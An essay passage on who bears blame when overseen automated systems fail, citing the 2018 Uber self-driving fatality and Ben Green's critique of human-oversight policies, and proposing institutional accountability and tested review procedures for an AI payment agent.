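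Blame for an accident can fall unevenly on a company and the person overseeing its system. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

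In 2022, Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, extended the criticism to public policy. He examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He argued that requiring oversight can therefore make matters worse, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and shifts responsibility from the institution to the person overseeing the system. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

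The measured catch rates support Green's premise for people who answer long runs of prompts, but not for every kind of oversight. A clerk who calls a supplier on a known number gets information that neither the agent nor the fraudster controls, and removing her would remove that check. The criticism is strongest where approval is the main safeguard and nobody has measured whether it works.

One response is to move accountability up to people with more control. Unlike a clerk, a senior manager can hire a second reviewer or reduce the payment limit, which is a good argument for the British regime. But a manager who doesn't understand the agent could become the new crumple zone. Judging her by whether she took reasonable steps, rather than by the outcome alone, reduces that risk.

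Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises this as requiring an institution to justify using the system and evaluate it, after which the decision would go through democratic review. A manufacturer does not answer to voters, but before allowing the agent to make payments, its board could require evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

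The company can also decide in advance how it will treat mistakes. If the clerk skips a required telephone call, she has broken a rule she could have followed. If she makes every required check and still approves a convincing forgery, the procedure failed, and the auditor should look at what her screen showed and how many requests she had that day. If tests with planted errors have already shown that reviewers miss four in ten bad payments, and the chief financial officer chooses to continue, any bad payment that then gets through is a loss the officer accepted, regardless of who approved it.
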